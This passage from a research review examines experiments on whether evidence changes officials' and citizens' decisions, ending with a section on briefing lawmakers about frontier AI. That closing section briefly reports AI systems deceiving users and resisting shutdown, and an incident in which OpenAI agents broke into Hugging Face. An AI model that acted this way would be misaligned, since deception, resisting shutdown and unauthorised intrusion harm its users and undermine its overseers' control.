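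Senior officials could also see the attendance data for clinics that were not flagged, so the flag added almost no information, but it drew busy supervisors' attention to particular clinics. This supports the idea that officials act on data, though the data first had to get their attention. Supervising clinics was already part of their job, so responding to a flag did not require a new programme. The app itself roughly doubled inspections after six months, but after a year the increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

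### Emails and knowledge brokers in Canada

Organisations that send research to government often have to choose between cheap methods that reach many agencies and personal help for a few. Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009), in *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange*, compared three methods in 108 of Canada's 141 public health departments. The research was about promoting healthy weight in children, and each method went to 36 departments:

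- The first group had access to an online registry of research reviews, with short summaries.
- The second group had the registry and also received seven weekly emails, each linking to a relevant review.
- The third group had the registry, the emails and a knowledge broker, a specialist who helps officials find research and apply it. The broker contacted departments at least once a month, offered each a visit of one or two days and ran regional workshops.

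The main outcome was officials' rating, from 1 to 7, of how much research had influenced a recent decision. The three groups did not differ significantly. Dobbins and colleagues also counted how many of 11 well-supported policies and practices each department reported using, such as setting goals for individuals or involving families. This number rose by 1.67 more in departments that received the emails than in those with only the registry (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 2.97). Departments with a broker showed no detectable gain.

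Part of the email group's gain may not be due to the emails, because the group happened to start with about one policy fewer than the others. A group that scores low by chance tends to score closer to average the next time, even if nothing has changed. The email group's average rose from 5.5 to 6.9 policies, while the registry group's fell from 6.5 to 6.2, so the two ended only about 0.7 apart.

The broker's departments had received the same emails, yet their average fell from 6.5 to 6.1. If the emails worked, the broker must have cancelled out their effect. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that the broker may have slowed officials' decisions by spending time on building their general skills. They also found that emails seemed to work best in departments that already valued research, while brokers seemed to help those that did not. This pattern is plausible, but each group had only about 30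 departments left at follow-up, too few to establish it. The trial gives little reason to pay for a broker in every department, and only weak support for relying on emails.

### Proven letters that US cities stopped sending

In most of these experiments, officials received research done by others elsewhere. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied officials who had tested a policy themselves. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team. The trials tested "nudges", small changes to letters, emails and other messages. One tested a simpler letter asking people to pay overdue traffic fines. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from 15% to about 17%.

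This setting removed many of the usual obstacles to using evidence. City staff helped design each message, and the city's lawyers and communications staff could object before the trial began. The evidence came from the city's own residents. Afterwards, the team gave officials a short non-technical report and a presentation. Years later, several officials still mentioned the results, and in 14 of 15 cases they remembered them correctly.

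DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year contacting the departments to find out which messages they had kept using. The cities had adopted a nudge from only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. Adoption was only slightly more common after trials with a positive and statistically significant effect (30%) than after those with a zero or negative one (25%). It was 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects and 38% for the third with the largest, but chance could account for that difference.

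Adoption depended much more on whether the city had already been sending the message. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when the trial had changed an existing letter or email, but kept using the message in only 6 of 52 cases (12%) when they had created it for the trial. The 118 researchers, government workers and others who forecast the results had expected a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 55.

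The low overall adoption rate limited the cities' gains. If the effects lasted, adopting every nudge with a positive effect would have improved the cities' outcomes by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points from the nudges they actually adopted.

### Organisational inertia

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia, the tendency of an organisation to keep following its existing routines. In their account, a city first decides whether to send any message, which requires staff and a process, and then decides what the message should say. If the city already sends a message every year, it only has to decide what to say, and changing the text is easy.

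A city might test two letters, each of which would bring in $10,000 a year more than it costs. It would probably keep only the one that is a new version of a reminder its billing system already sends every quarter. A clerk replaces the text once, and the better version goes out from then on. The city had never sent the other letter before the trial, so every year someone has to compile the addresses, book the printer and find time to answer calls. If nobody does, the letter doesn't go out and nobody complains.

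The cities' decisions fit this account. In all 46 cases where a city did not adopt a new message, it sent nothing at all. If officials had disliked the nudges, some would have sent a plainer version instead. When the message already existed, cities seem to have paid attention to the results. They adopted the new version after 9 of the 10 trials with a statistically significant benefit, compared with 5 of the other 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that evidence can influence a decision when a routine for carrying it out already exists.

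Cost is an alternative explanation, because the city's budget covers an existing letter but not a new one. To test this, DellaVigna and colleagues compared paper messages with online ones, which cost almost nothing to send.

| Medium used in the trial | City adopted a new message | City adopted a change to an existing message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper only | 2 of 28 (7%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Online or text only | 4 of 24 (17%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

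The gap is about as large for online messages as for paper ones, so printing and postage cannot be the main reason for it. Staff time could still be a reason, but under the inertia explanation it is part of what makes a new routine hard to start.

The gap was just as large between trials within the same city, which suggests that it does not arise simply because cities that already send a message are better run. It also remained after adjusting for the policy area, the size of the effect and whether the original staff were still there. The departments in the study resembled those in similar cities in how many forms they put online and how often they changed them.

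However, the trials were not randomly assigned to use existing or new messages. Some new messages may have served a temporary purpose, such as a recruitment drive, giving the city less reason to repeat them, and the adjustments would not fully capture that. With a gap of 55 points, routine very probably matters a great deal, but the gap may overstate how much adoption would rise if researchers chose to test existing letters.

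To find out what would help adoption, DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed officials from 25 trials whose successful nudges the city had not adopted, and 45 other city officials. Both groups rated priority from decision-makers as the most helpful change, and stronger evidence and reminders as the least helpful. One official said that evaluation was "an 'extra' on top of employees doing their regular jobs".

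The US result seems much more pessimistic than the Brazilian one because the two studies measured different things. The US figure of 27% is the share of nudges that cities adopted, including many changes to existing letters. The Brazilian figure of 10.3 percentage points is the increase in the share of towns using reminders, most of which had not used them before. The closest US equivalent is the 12% of new messages that cities kept. By that comparison, hearing about research from other places led about as many governments to start something new as running their own trial did, whether or not the trial succeeded.

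The Brazilian session also reached the person who sets the town's priorities, an advantage the surveyed US officials said they lacked. A mayor can tell the tax office to start sending letters, but a staff member who helped run a trial may have to persuade a superior first.

Fit with routine may have mattered in Brazil too. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session was far more likely to persuade towns that already sent letters to improve them than to persuade other towns to start. But Hjort and colleagues had not recorded which towns sent letters before the convention, so DellaVigna and colleagues had to infer it. Under one definition of an improved letter, their estimates imply that the session persuaded 212% of the relevant towns, which is impossible. They acknowledge that a different model also fits the data, so the reanalysis is weak evidence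 that routine matters.

### Results and spending on cash transfers

Changing a letter costs little and rarely starts a political fight. In *Program Evaluations and Policy Spending*, Rao (2024) examined the much larger decision of how much governments spend on conditional cash transfers, which pay poor families on conditions such as keeping their children in school. Rao compared the results of 128 evaluations of programmes in Latin America and the Caribbean from 2000 to 2015 with later spending on the same programmes.

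Governments did not spend noticeably more on a programme after better results. A positive and statistically significant evaluation was associated with about $1.65 million more in spending than a finding of no effect, a difference of less than 1% of the average annual change in spending. Rao also found that spending was not related to whether results differed from earlier evidence or to how positively researchers described them. A country's combined evidence did not predict its spending either, as it might have if governments were reasonably waiting for more than a single study.

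Rao thinks the more likely explanation is that acting on the results was politically difficult. Taking money away from poor families is unpopular, and finding more money for them is hard. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation because, according to VoxDev's *The evidence gap on evidence use* (2026), researchers had carried out more than half of the evaluations together with the governments running the programmes, and more than half of the finance ministers had PhDs, mostly in economics.

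Better results did, however, predict higher spending when they were available within about four years of the year they measured. The relationship was strongest when the party in power during that year was still in power when the results came out. A government can take credit for its own successful programme, but it may gain little from proving its predecessor right. Rao found that governments did not respond more to randomised trials, to papers in leading journals or to results that applied to a broader population. Because she tested several characteristics, it was more likely that one would appear to matter by chance, so the result on timing is promising but not firm.

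Rao's study is not an experiment, and spending is an imperfect measure of whether a government used a result. A finance ministry that planned to cut a programme by $50 million might read a favourable evaluation and leave the budget unchanged. The evaluation would have saved the programme, but spending would not have risen. A government might also change who qualifies or what families have to do, without spending more. And a programme that works well may already have enough money. Still, if results often determined how much governments spent, some relationship between the two should have appeared across 128 evaluations. None did, which suggests that good evidence alone seldom changes a large budget.

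### Disappointing results and the wish to experiment

Evidence can also affect whether officials want more evidence. For *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List first tested small financial incentives for opening college savings accounts. Most US states offer such incentives, but nobody had tested them in an experiment before. The incentives did not increase participation.

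Briscese and List then surveyed state officials who run these accounts and similar savings programmes. The officials predicted the results, and a randomly chosen group then saw them. Most had been too optimistic, and those who saw the results lowered their opinion of the incentives, as the deficit model predicts. But they also became less interested in paying for further experiments, although their wrong predictions were a good reason to test more.

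Some loss of interest could be sensible. An official who learns that an incentive doesn't work has less reason to test it again, and might conclude that the money would do more good elsewhere. She might also distrust the study without disliking experiments. The officials were asked about a hypothetical budget, so they may have been expressing disappointment more than describing what they would do.

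A follow-up should help to separate these explanations. In a plan dated May 2026, Briscese and List describe a survey of 100 to 300 state officials who run savings programmes. It uses a published trial in which telling employees about their colleagues' savings did not change how much they saved. One group of officials will not see the trial's results, a second will see them, and a third will see them with an explanation of why the trial is reliable. If officials lose interest because they distrust the trial, those given the explanation should lose less interest. If they dislike experiments that produce bad news, the explanation should make little difference.

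The officials will also divide 100 lottery tickets between two prizes: free help from University of Chicago researchers to evaluate a programme of their choice, and a $1,000 donation to charity in their name. This gives them something to lose by choosing an evaluation they don't want. Briscese and List will also ask whether officials fear bad publicity, budget cuts or damage to their careers if an evaluation finds that a programme has failed.

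That fear may be justified. In the first study, members of the US public also saw the disappointing results. They still supported experiments, but they had less trust in the institution running the programme, including in its competence and integrity. Explaining the value of learning from unexpected results restored some of that trust. An official might therefore be right to expect that the public will approve of testing a programme but blame the agency if it fails.

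### When an official can act on the evidence

The cases of adoption have much in common. Reminder letters were cheap, mayors wanted the revenue, and a mayor could order the letters without passing a law. Rewording an existing letter was even easier. Because these advantages usually came together, the studies can't show exactly how much each one contributed to adoption, but some comparisons help to separate their effects.

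Low cost does not ensure that a policy lasts, since cities stopped sending most of their new online messages even though sending them was nearly free. High cost may still prevent adoption. Hjort and colleagues deliberately chose a cheap and simple policy, and warn that mayors might respond differently to evidence for an expensive one. A mayor could believe in an early-childhood programme, for example, and still be unable to pay for its staff and buildings every year.

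Authority probably explains part of the difference between the Brazilian mayors and the officials in Canada and the United States. Dobbins and colleagues tried to recruit the person most directly responsible for decisions on children's weight, but 35% of those who took part were front-line staff. An email can persuade front-line staff without changing what their department does. Sending the same brief to the head of the department might work better, though a head who relies on staff to carry out the policy may also need to persuade them.

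The largest measured difference in adoption is between policies that fit an agency's existing routines and those that don't. Researchers can often improve the fit by testing a change to a letter, form or inspection that the agency already uses. But the most valuable policy may be one that no existing routine can deliver. In that case, the agency needs to decide before the trial who will run the policy afterwards and which budget will pay for it. An experiment could test whether this increases adoption by asking a random half of agencies to make that commitment in advance.

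High political stakes can block a policy even when the routine for carrying it out exists. Governments already had offices, payment systems and annual budgets for cash transfers, so they could change the amount without creating a new process. They also had plenty of evidence, but they often had no reason to accept the political damage from following it, and another evaluation would not have changed that.

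## Whether officials respond to information more than the public does

Evidence has changed some officials' decisions and had no effect on many others. Most experiments on officials included no citizens, so they cannot show whether officials respond more than the public does to the same evidence.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare officials and citizens fairly, researchers need to use the same information and the same outcome measure for both groups, and randomly choose who in each group receives the information. Random assignment matters because officials and citizens may start with different opinions. Suppose citizens rate a policy 5 on a seven-point scale with a brief and 4 without it, while officials rate it 6 with the brief and 5.5 without it. Officials who read the brief rate the policy higher than citizens who read it, but the brief raised officials' ratings by only half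 as much.

Comparing separate experiments on officials and the public can easily mislead. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023) reports that result from a survey experiment with 534 US state legislators. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that such corrections had no effect when citizens also received competing information. The contrast may have nothing to do with holding office, since corrections without competing information had moderated citizens' views too.

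Officials are also scarce. Suppose researchers test a message on 100 officials and 1,000 citizens, and half of each group receives it. Measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is

√(1/50 + 1/50 + 1/500 + 1/500) = 0.21,

so the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.59. If the message moved citizens by 0.11 standard deviations, officials could ignore it entirely and the two groups would probably still look alike.

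### Paired experiments on elites and citizens

In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 treatment effects from 26 studies that had run the same experiment on political elites and on ordinary people. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), more than 98% of the effects did not differ in direction between the two groups. After Kertzer corrected for the number of tests, only 19 of the 162 (12%) differed significantly in size.

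Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this result held up under many checks but was less informative than it seemed. When they removed 23 effects they considered unsuitable, such as placebos and non-political outcomes, and pooled similar ones, the share that differed significantly between elites and citizens rose to 23%. They also found that only 28 of the treatments had significant effects on citizens and only 30 on elites. If neither group pays attention to a message, both will show no effect, and comparing them can't show how they respond to messages they do take in.

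Elites and citizens responded significantly differently to 12 (43%) of the 28 treatments that moved citizens, and to 63% of the 30 that moved elites. These shares probably exaggerate the usual gap between the groups, because selecting treatments with a significant effect in one group tends to favor cases where chance made that group's result differ more from the other's. Guntermann and Lenz consider the numbers too small for strong conclusions.

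Many of the experiments in Kertzer's comparison tested well-known psychological biases instead of responses to evidence. The comparison is therefore a good reason not to assume that officials think very differently from the public, but it doesn't establish that both groups respond equally to facts. The answer may also depend on the subject. *Out of the Loop Again* cites several studies that found relatively large gaps between elites and the public on nuclear weapons.

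### Opinion pieces read by professionals and the public

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, came closer to comparing how the two groups respond to facts and arguments. They recruited 3,571 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 2,181 policy professionals. They randomly assigned people to read one real newspaper opinion piece or none, then asked everyone the same policy questions. Both groups read pieces from libertarian sources on four subjects. The effects below are in standard deviations.

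| Subject of the piece | Effect on the public | Effect on professionals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amtrak, the US passenger railway | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A flat tax | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Veterans | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Wall Street | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The professionals' opinions moved about half as far as the public's on average, and the difference was statistically significant on every subject except Wall Street. Among those who read nothing, the average opinions of professionals and the public were within 0.14 standard deviations of each other on all four subjects, so prior agreement with the pieces does not by itself explain why the professionals moved less.

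Haste also explains the smaller effect poorly. *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* corrects the published reading times and shows that professionals spent 17 seconds less per piece than the public on average, but 31 seconds longer on the veterans piece, where the gap in persuasion was largest. The professionals more likely had heard many of the arguments before and held firmer opinions. That would be a good reason to change their views less, so the smaller effect does not show that they were closed-minded.

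Only some of these professionals were officials. The list of 32,498 people included congressional staff, state legislators and their aides, but also journalists, academics, lobbyists and bankers. Fewer than 7% of them completed the survey, and they were unpaid, while the public participants received a dollar. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people who work on policy are harder to persuade than the public, but weaker evidence about elected politicians.

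### When politicians have to justify an answer

Politicians may also use evidence differently when they expect to defend their conclusions. To test this, researchers gave 889 Danish city councillors and 2,109 citizens a table of raw numbers about two suppliers of elder care. Respondents had to work out the satisfaction rates, which were 83% for one supplier and 75% for the other.

When the suppliers had neutral names, people's political views did not noticeably affect their answers. Other respondents learned that one supplier was municipal and the other private, a distinction that divides Danish politics. Some of them also had to write an argument for their answer that they could use in a discussion with someone who thought the other supplier was better. The percentages below are the estimated chances of identifying the better supplier, for people whose views the figures contradicted most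 and for those whose views they supported most.

| | Figures contradict views | Figures support views | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Councillors | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Councillors who had to justify their answer | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Citizens | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Citizens who had to justify their answer | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

When they did not have to justify their answers, the councillors and the citizens did not differ significantly in bias. Having to justify their answers made the councillors more biased and seemed to make the citizens less biased. The improvement among citizens was not quite statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was.

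In a second experiment, with 718 councillors and 1,063 citizens, councillors who had to justify their answers spent 21% longer looking at the information than those who did not, and citizens who had to do so spent 15% longer. The councillors apparently used some of that extra effort to defend what they already believed.

Experience in office may explain why. The requirement to justify their answers had no detectable effect on councillors first elected the year before, but it increased bias among those who had served at least five years. When the figures were unwelcome, experienced councillors also more often based their arguments on local conditions instead of the table. An interest in politics does not seem to be the cause, because the most politically interested citizens improved most under the same requirement. The researchers did not design the experiment to explain the difference, so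 this explanation is plausible but not established.

Accountability doesn't always make politicians less accurate. In another experiment, US state legislators who received letters about the reputational and electoral risks of making false statements were less likely to get a negative rating from fact-checkers. Unlike the Danish councillors, who had to prepare for an argument, these legislators had reason to fear that someone would check their facts. Making it likely that others will notice an official's errors may therefore be much more useful than asking the official to defend a position.

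### How far facts move the public

The public does respond to evidence, but its response varies greatly with the kind of message. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* (Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues, 2020) combined 36 studies in which some people learned how well a policy worked. Evidence that it worked raised support by 0.11 standard deviations, equivalent to going from 50% to 54%. Evidence that it failed reduced support by 0.14 standard deviations, equivalent to going from 50% to 44%. Most of the studies were at high risk of bias, so these modest effects may be overestimates.

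Telling people that scientists agree has a larger immediate effect, though mainly on what they think scientists believe. In experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, these messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations but their own belief in the facts by only 0.12. People can learn what scientists think without fully adopting their view, just as legislators can learn what voters want without agreeing with them.

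Newer research finds that people do not usually reject facts that challenge their politics. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports lasting gains in this belief, although the question sharply divides Americans. In *Scientific Evidence and Belief Updating in Polarized Media Environments*, Bertoni, Falco and colleagues found that Italians moved their beliefs about contested reforms towards the scientific evidence, largely regardless of the politics of the media outlet that reported it. But people can be less receptive during a political fight, according to *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*.

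Conversations with AI chatbots have moved people much further than short messages have. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held but most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view while remaining truthful. Among participants who were not warned about the chatbot, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or 0.84 standard deviations. About a third abandoned the belief completely.

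A chatbot can answer each person's own objections, and DiGiuseppe and Robison cite 2025 research suggesting that the amount of information it supplies also matters. Many earlier messages may therefore have had little effect on the public because they were short and generic. But 0.84 is not directly comparable with the 0.11 from policy evidence. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who held a mistaken belief, some of whom might have answered differently the second time anyway, and had no comparison group that skipped the conversation. They also measured beliefs immediately after the conversation.

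The effect also depended on trust. A warning that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party, with a picture of the head of OpenAI beside a politician from the other side, reduced persuasion by 28%. Participants who saw it wrote and argued more, so the warning did not simply make them lose interest. Like the Danish councillors, they put in more effort and became harder to persuade. The warning also reduced their support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy. An official who relies on a chatbot for evidence might therefore face public criticism, even if the evidence is accurate.

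### Officials and the public at each of the four steps

The first step is the gap in knowledge, which is smaller for officials. In the paired surveys described earlier, they were more accurate than the public about contested facts and slightly better at estimating public opinion. They therefore have less to learn from a general message, and a smaller effect on them could simply mean that more of them already knew the answer. An official may have much more use than a citizen for the answer to a narrow question, such as what a bill would change in existing law, but these surveys did not include such questions.

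Reception is the step with the least evidence comparing officials with the public. Researchers have tracked whether legislators' offices open their emails, but nobody has sent the same emails to a sample of citizens. Survey experiments can't compare reception because they show the information to everyone who takes part. Even if both groups received the same email, open rates would be hard to compare, since an aide may read it and tell the legislator about it. To measure reception fairly, researchers would have to ask both groups about the contents some days later, including people whose email nobody opened.

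Officials and the public can best be compared at the third step, belief revision. Policy professionals moved about half as far as the public after reading the opinion pieces, while Danish councillors were about as biased as citizens until they had to justify their answers. Officials, like the public, show both motivated reasoning and openness to evidence. Good Authority describes a one-point rise in support, on a seven-point scale, among local officials who saw strong evidence. That seems large next to the 0.11 standard deviations reported by Reynolds and colleagues, but the opinion pieces moved the public by 0.4 to 0.9 points on a scale of the same length. No citizens read the same evidence as the local officials, so the result can't show which group was more responsive.

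There is almost no fair comparison for the final step, the decision, because citizens don't cast roll-call votes or set a town's tax policy. Their closest equivalent is voting in elections. The coordinated trials of voter information described earlier, known as Metaketa, found little or no effect on how people voted. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose.

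By comparison, the roughly 10-point increase in the use of tax reminders where Brazilian mayors attended a session looks large. The difference may come from the kind of decision rather than from who was making it. A voter choosing between candidates weighs dozens of issues along with party and character, so one more fact seldom changes the choice, while the mayors had a single, cheap policy to consider. A fairer test would give the same facts about a single measure to citizens before a referendum and to legislators before a vote on it.

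### Why holding office could help or hinder

Supporters of briefing officials can point out that officials have staff, expertise and the authority to act on what they learn. The Danish councillors were also better than the citizens at reading the table, even when it contradicted their views, at least before they had to justify their answers.

These advantages help only if officials want an accurate answer. Many owe their position to a party and have made public promises, so changing their mind can look like weakness. A councillor who changes her mind about private elder care may have to explain it to her party and to voters who remember her old speeches, while a citizen may not have to tell anyone. In five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, the political scientist Bram found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power.

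Expertise can also make people more confident in their opinions and less open to other views. Other survey experiments have found that US state and local officials tend to see constituents who disagree with them as less informed. An experienced official may be right to trust her own knowledge over a single brief, but the same confidence can keep her from correcting a mistake. Officials also face so many competing demands that even an open-minded one may never read the evidence.

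Some differences between officials and the public may come from who becomes an official rather than from holding office. Kertzer found that elites' and citizens' opinions on foreign policy were much more alike after he adjusted for demographic differences. The unadjusted correlation across questions was 0.38 in 2016, while the adjusted correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.90 across the years he studied. The Danish results suggest instead that experience in office matters, since newly elected councillors did not share their experienced colleagues' reaction. Testing the same people before they take office and again some years later could help researchers separate the two explanations.

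### When one person decides for a city

Informing an official can be worth much more than informing a citizen even if both respond equally. Suppose reminder letters would bring a town $50,000 a year, and a brief makes any reader 10 percentage points more likely to support them. If the mayor can order the letters alone, briefing her is worth

0.10 × $50,000 = $5,000

a year on average. Now suppose the town holds a referendum instead, and a single vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding it. Briefing one voter is then worth

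0.10 × 0.001 × $50,000 = $5.

The sender could instead inform all 10,000 voters, which would cost $20,000 at $2 each. That would raise support by 10 points, enough to win a referendum that was heading for 45%. Briefing ten mayors at $200 each would cost $2,000 and lead one town to adopt the letters on average. If mayors responded only half as strongly as voters, as the policy professionals did to the opinion pieces, the sender would need to brief 20 mayors for $4,000. That is still a fifth of the cost of informing the voters, though the sender could not be sure that any particular town would act.

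The advantage of informing an official shrinks when power is shared, as in a legislature or a town where the mayor needs the council's approval. Informing the public can also be the better choice when the official already knows the facts but has no reason to act on them, because voters who care about the issue can provide one.

An official's mistakes also have larger consequences than those of a misinformed citizen, who is usually outvoted. A mayor who believes a misleading study can commit the whole town to a policy that doesn't work.

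## What the experiments imply for briefing policymakers on frontier AI

One official's decision can bind many people, so campaigners, researchers and companies compete to brief officials on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. They have little direct evidence about whether these briefings work. The largest experiment on the subject is five years old, and the best-known briefing campaign had no comparison group.

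### An email experiment from 2021

Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021 for *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. Each office was randomly assigned one of six messages. Some contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank and linked to its website. The messages also stressed either economic and geopolitical competition or ethical and social effects. All invited legislators to a webinar that December.

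Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if it clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The ethical and economic messages drew equal engagement.

These are relative increases. If 5% of offices had engaged with the control message, expert information would have brought the figure to 6.4% and stories to 6.7%. Schiff and Schiff call the stories at least as persuasive as expert information, but they measured interest rather than persuasion or decisions. An aide might read about the wrongful arrest and still think the police should keep the technology. The control message had only a website to click on, so some of the extra clicks may have come from the more interesting links in the other messages.

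The experiment also took place about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when AI was new to most legislators. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage. Many more states have AI laws now, so an email about AI is probably less novel. Legislatures with more staff and resources also engaged more, so a mass email may miss the legislators with the least access to expertise.

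### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and relies on meetings more than mass emails. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126, and only staff attended the other 14. About 42% of the briefings were for the House of Commons, 35% for the House of Lords, and the rest for the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

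By February 2026, over 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's statement, which calls for binding UK regulation of the most powerful AI systems. It cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It does not mention a ban, so signing it does not commit anyone to supporting one, although MPs called for a ban in debates in December 2025.

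It would be wrong to conclude that about 70% of briefings succeeded. Some supporters may never have had a briefing, since García Martínez reports that public statements by early supporters drew in people whom ControlAI had not contacted. There is also no comparison group, so we don't know how many of the briefed supporters would have signed anyway. A parliamentarian who agrees to a meeting about extinction is probably more worried about AI than one who ignores the invitation.

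At the same time, constituents were also using ControlAI's online tool to email their MPs. In Michigan, a few dozen calls from constituents seem to have been enough to change votes without any briefing. García Martínez also acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development made parliamentarians more receptive. Support grew slowly until about 40 to 50 people had signed, then faster as supporters introduced their colleagues. Zelizer's results for officemates make it plausible that these introductions explain the faster growth, but growing news coverage could have produced the same pattern.

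The account comes from the person who ran the briefings, and organisations are more likely to publicise campaigns that go well. The meetings also combined information with a request to sign, so even a comparison with a group that received neither could not have isolated the effect of the information.

There is still a good case for such briefings. According to García Martínez, UK parliamentarians often have only two to five staff to cover every subject and no time to search for technical papers. Many were surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive users or resist being shut down, no engineer has programmed them to. García Martínez also quotes an advocate who, in December 2024, met at least five US congressional offices that were surprised that whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. These are advocates' anecdotes, but they describe gaps in knowledge that a short conversation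 could fill.

If researchers and safety groups don't brief officials, officials will hear mostly from AI companies, which will brief them anyway. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to a count cited by García Martínez, though many of them presumably worked on subjects other than AI.

The campaign also showed that political insiders can misjudge what officials will accept. The staff and MPs who first saw the statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The briefings may have changed minds, or they may have reached people who already agreed and only needed to be asked. Either outcome is useful to a campaign, but only changed minds would support the information deficit model.

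### Where officials now learn about AI

Many US officials now use AI as a source of information. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. AI informed the views of 27% of them, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Some 42% used it for background research on policies and issues, and about 60% used it at least once a day.

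The state legislators Crowley and colleagues interviewed were far less likely than Penta's respondents to say they used AI in their work. But the Penta survey included senior staff, who do more of the research and drafting, and AI use grew quickly after the interviews.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% vs. 57%) and to find it helpful in shaping their views (30% vs. 23%). Democrats were more likely not to use it in their daily work (13% vs. 5%). The two parties may therefore come to a briefing with different experience of what AI can do.

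An official can now ask a chatbot to check a briefing's claims or supply the other side's arguments. This could help accurate briefings and expose misleading ones. But the companies that build chatbots have a stake in how governments regulate them, so an official who discounts what a company's lobbyist says has some reason to be careful with its chatbot.

The Penta figures measure how often officials use AI, not how much they know about it. Someone can draft memos with a chatbot every day without knowing how companies test their models or which laws apply to them. A factual quiz like the one Lee and colleagues gave officials on other subjects would better show what a briefing needs to cover.

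### The September 2026 Senate briefing

On 16 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a private, bipartisan briefing for US senators on the dangers of AI. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists the planned speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and prominent critic of AI's direction; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher. Cotra had investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plan was for a one-hour session with no speakers from AI companies.

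*Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026) reports that Hinton warned as he left that perhaps a year remained to set limits. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Tegmark thought concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. But speakers are poor judges of their own influence, and the senators' later actions are better evidence of it.

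A week later, Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders had already announced the bill on 3 September, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, so the briefing did not prompt it.

Other senators were already working on AI bills. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Sources close to the talks said an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motivation, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse). The day before the briefing, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for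 a vote on another AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

By 29 September, the bipartisan talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that the committee would not act before the November election. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement on the bill. At a hearing the next day, senators were divided over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

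The briefing may still have had an effect. Some senators may have learned a lot from it, and the talks could have stalled anyway. A security breach, a resignation, an election campaign and the briefing all came within about two months, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them. But Cruz's explanation was disagreement, which another briefing might not have resolved.

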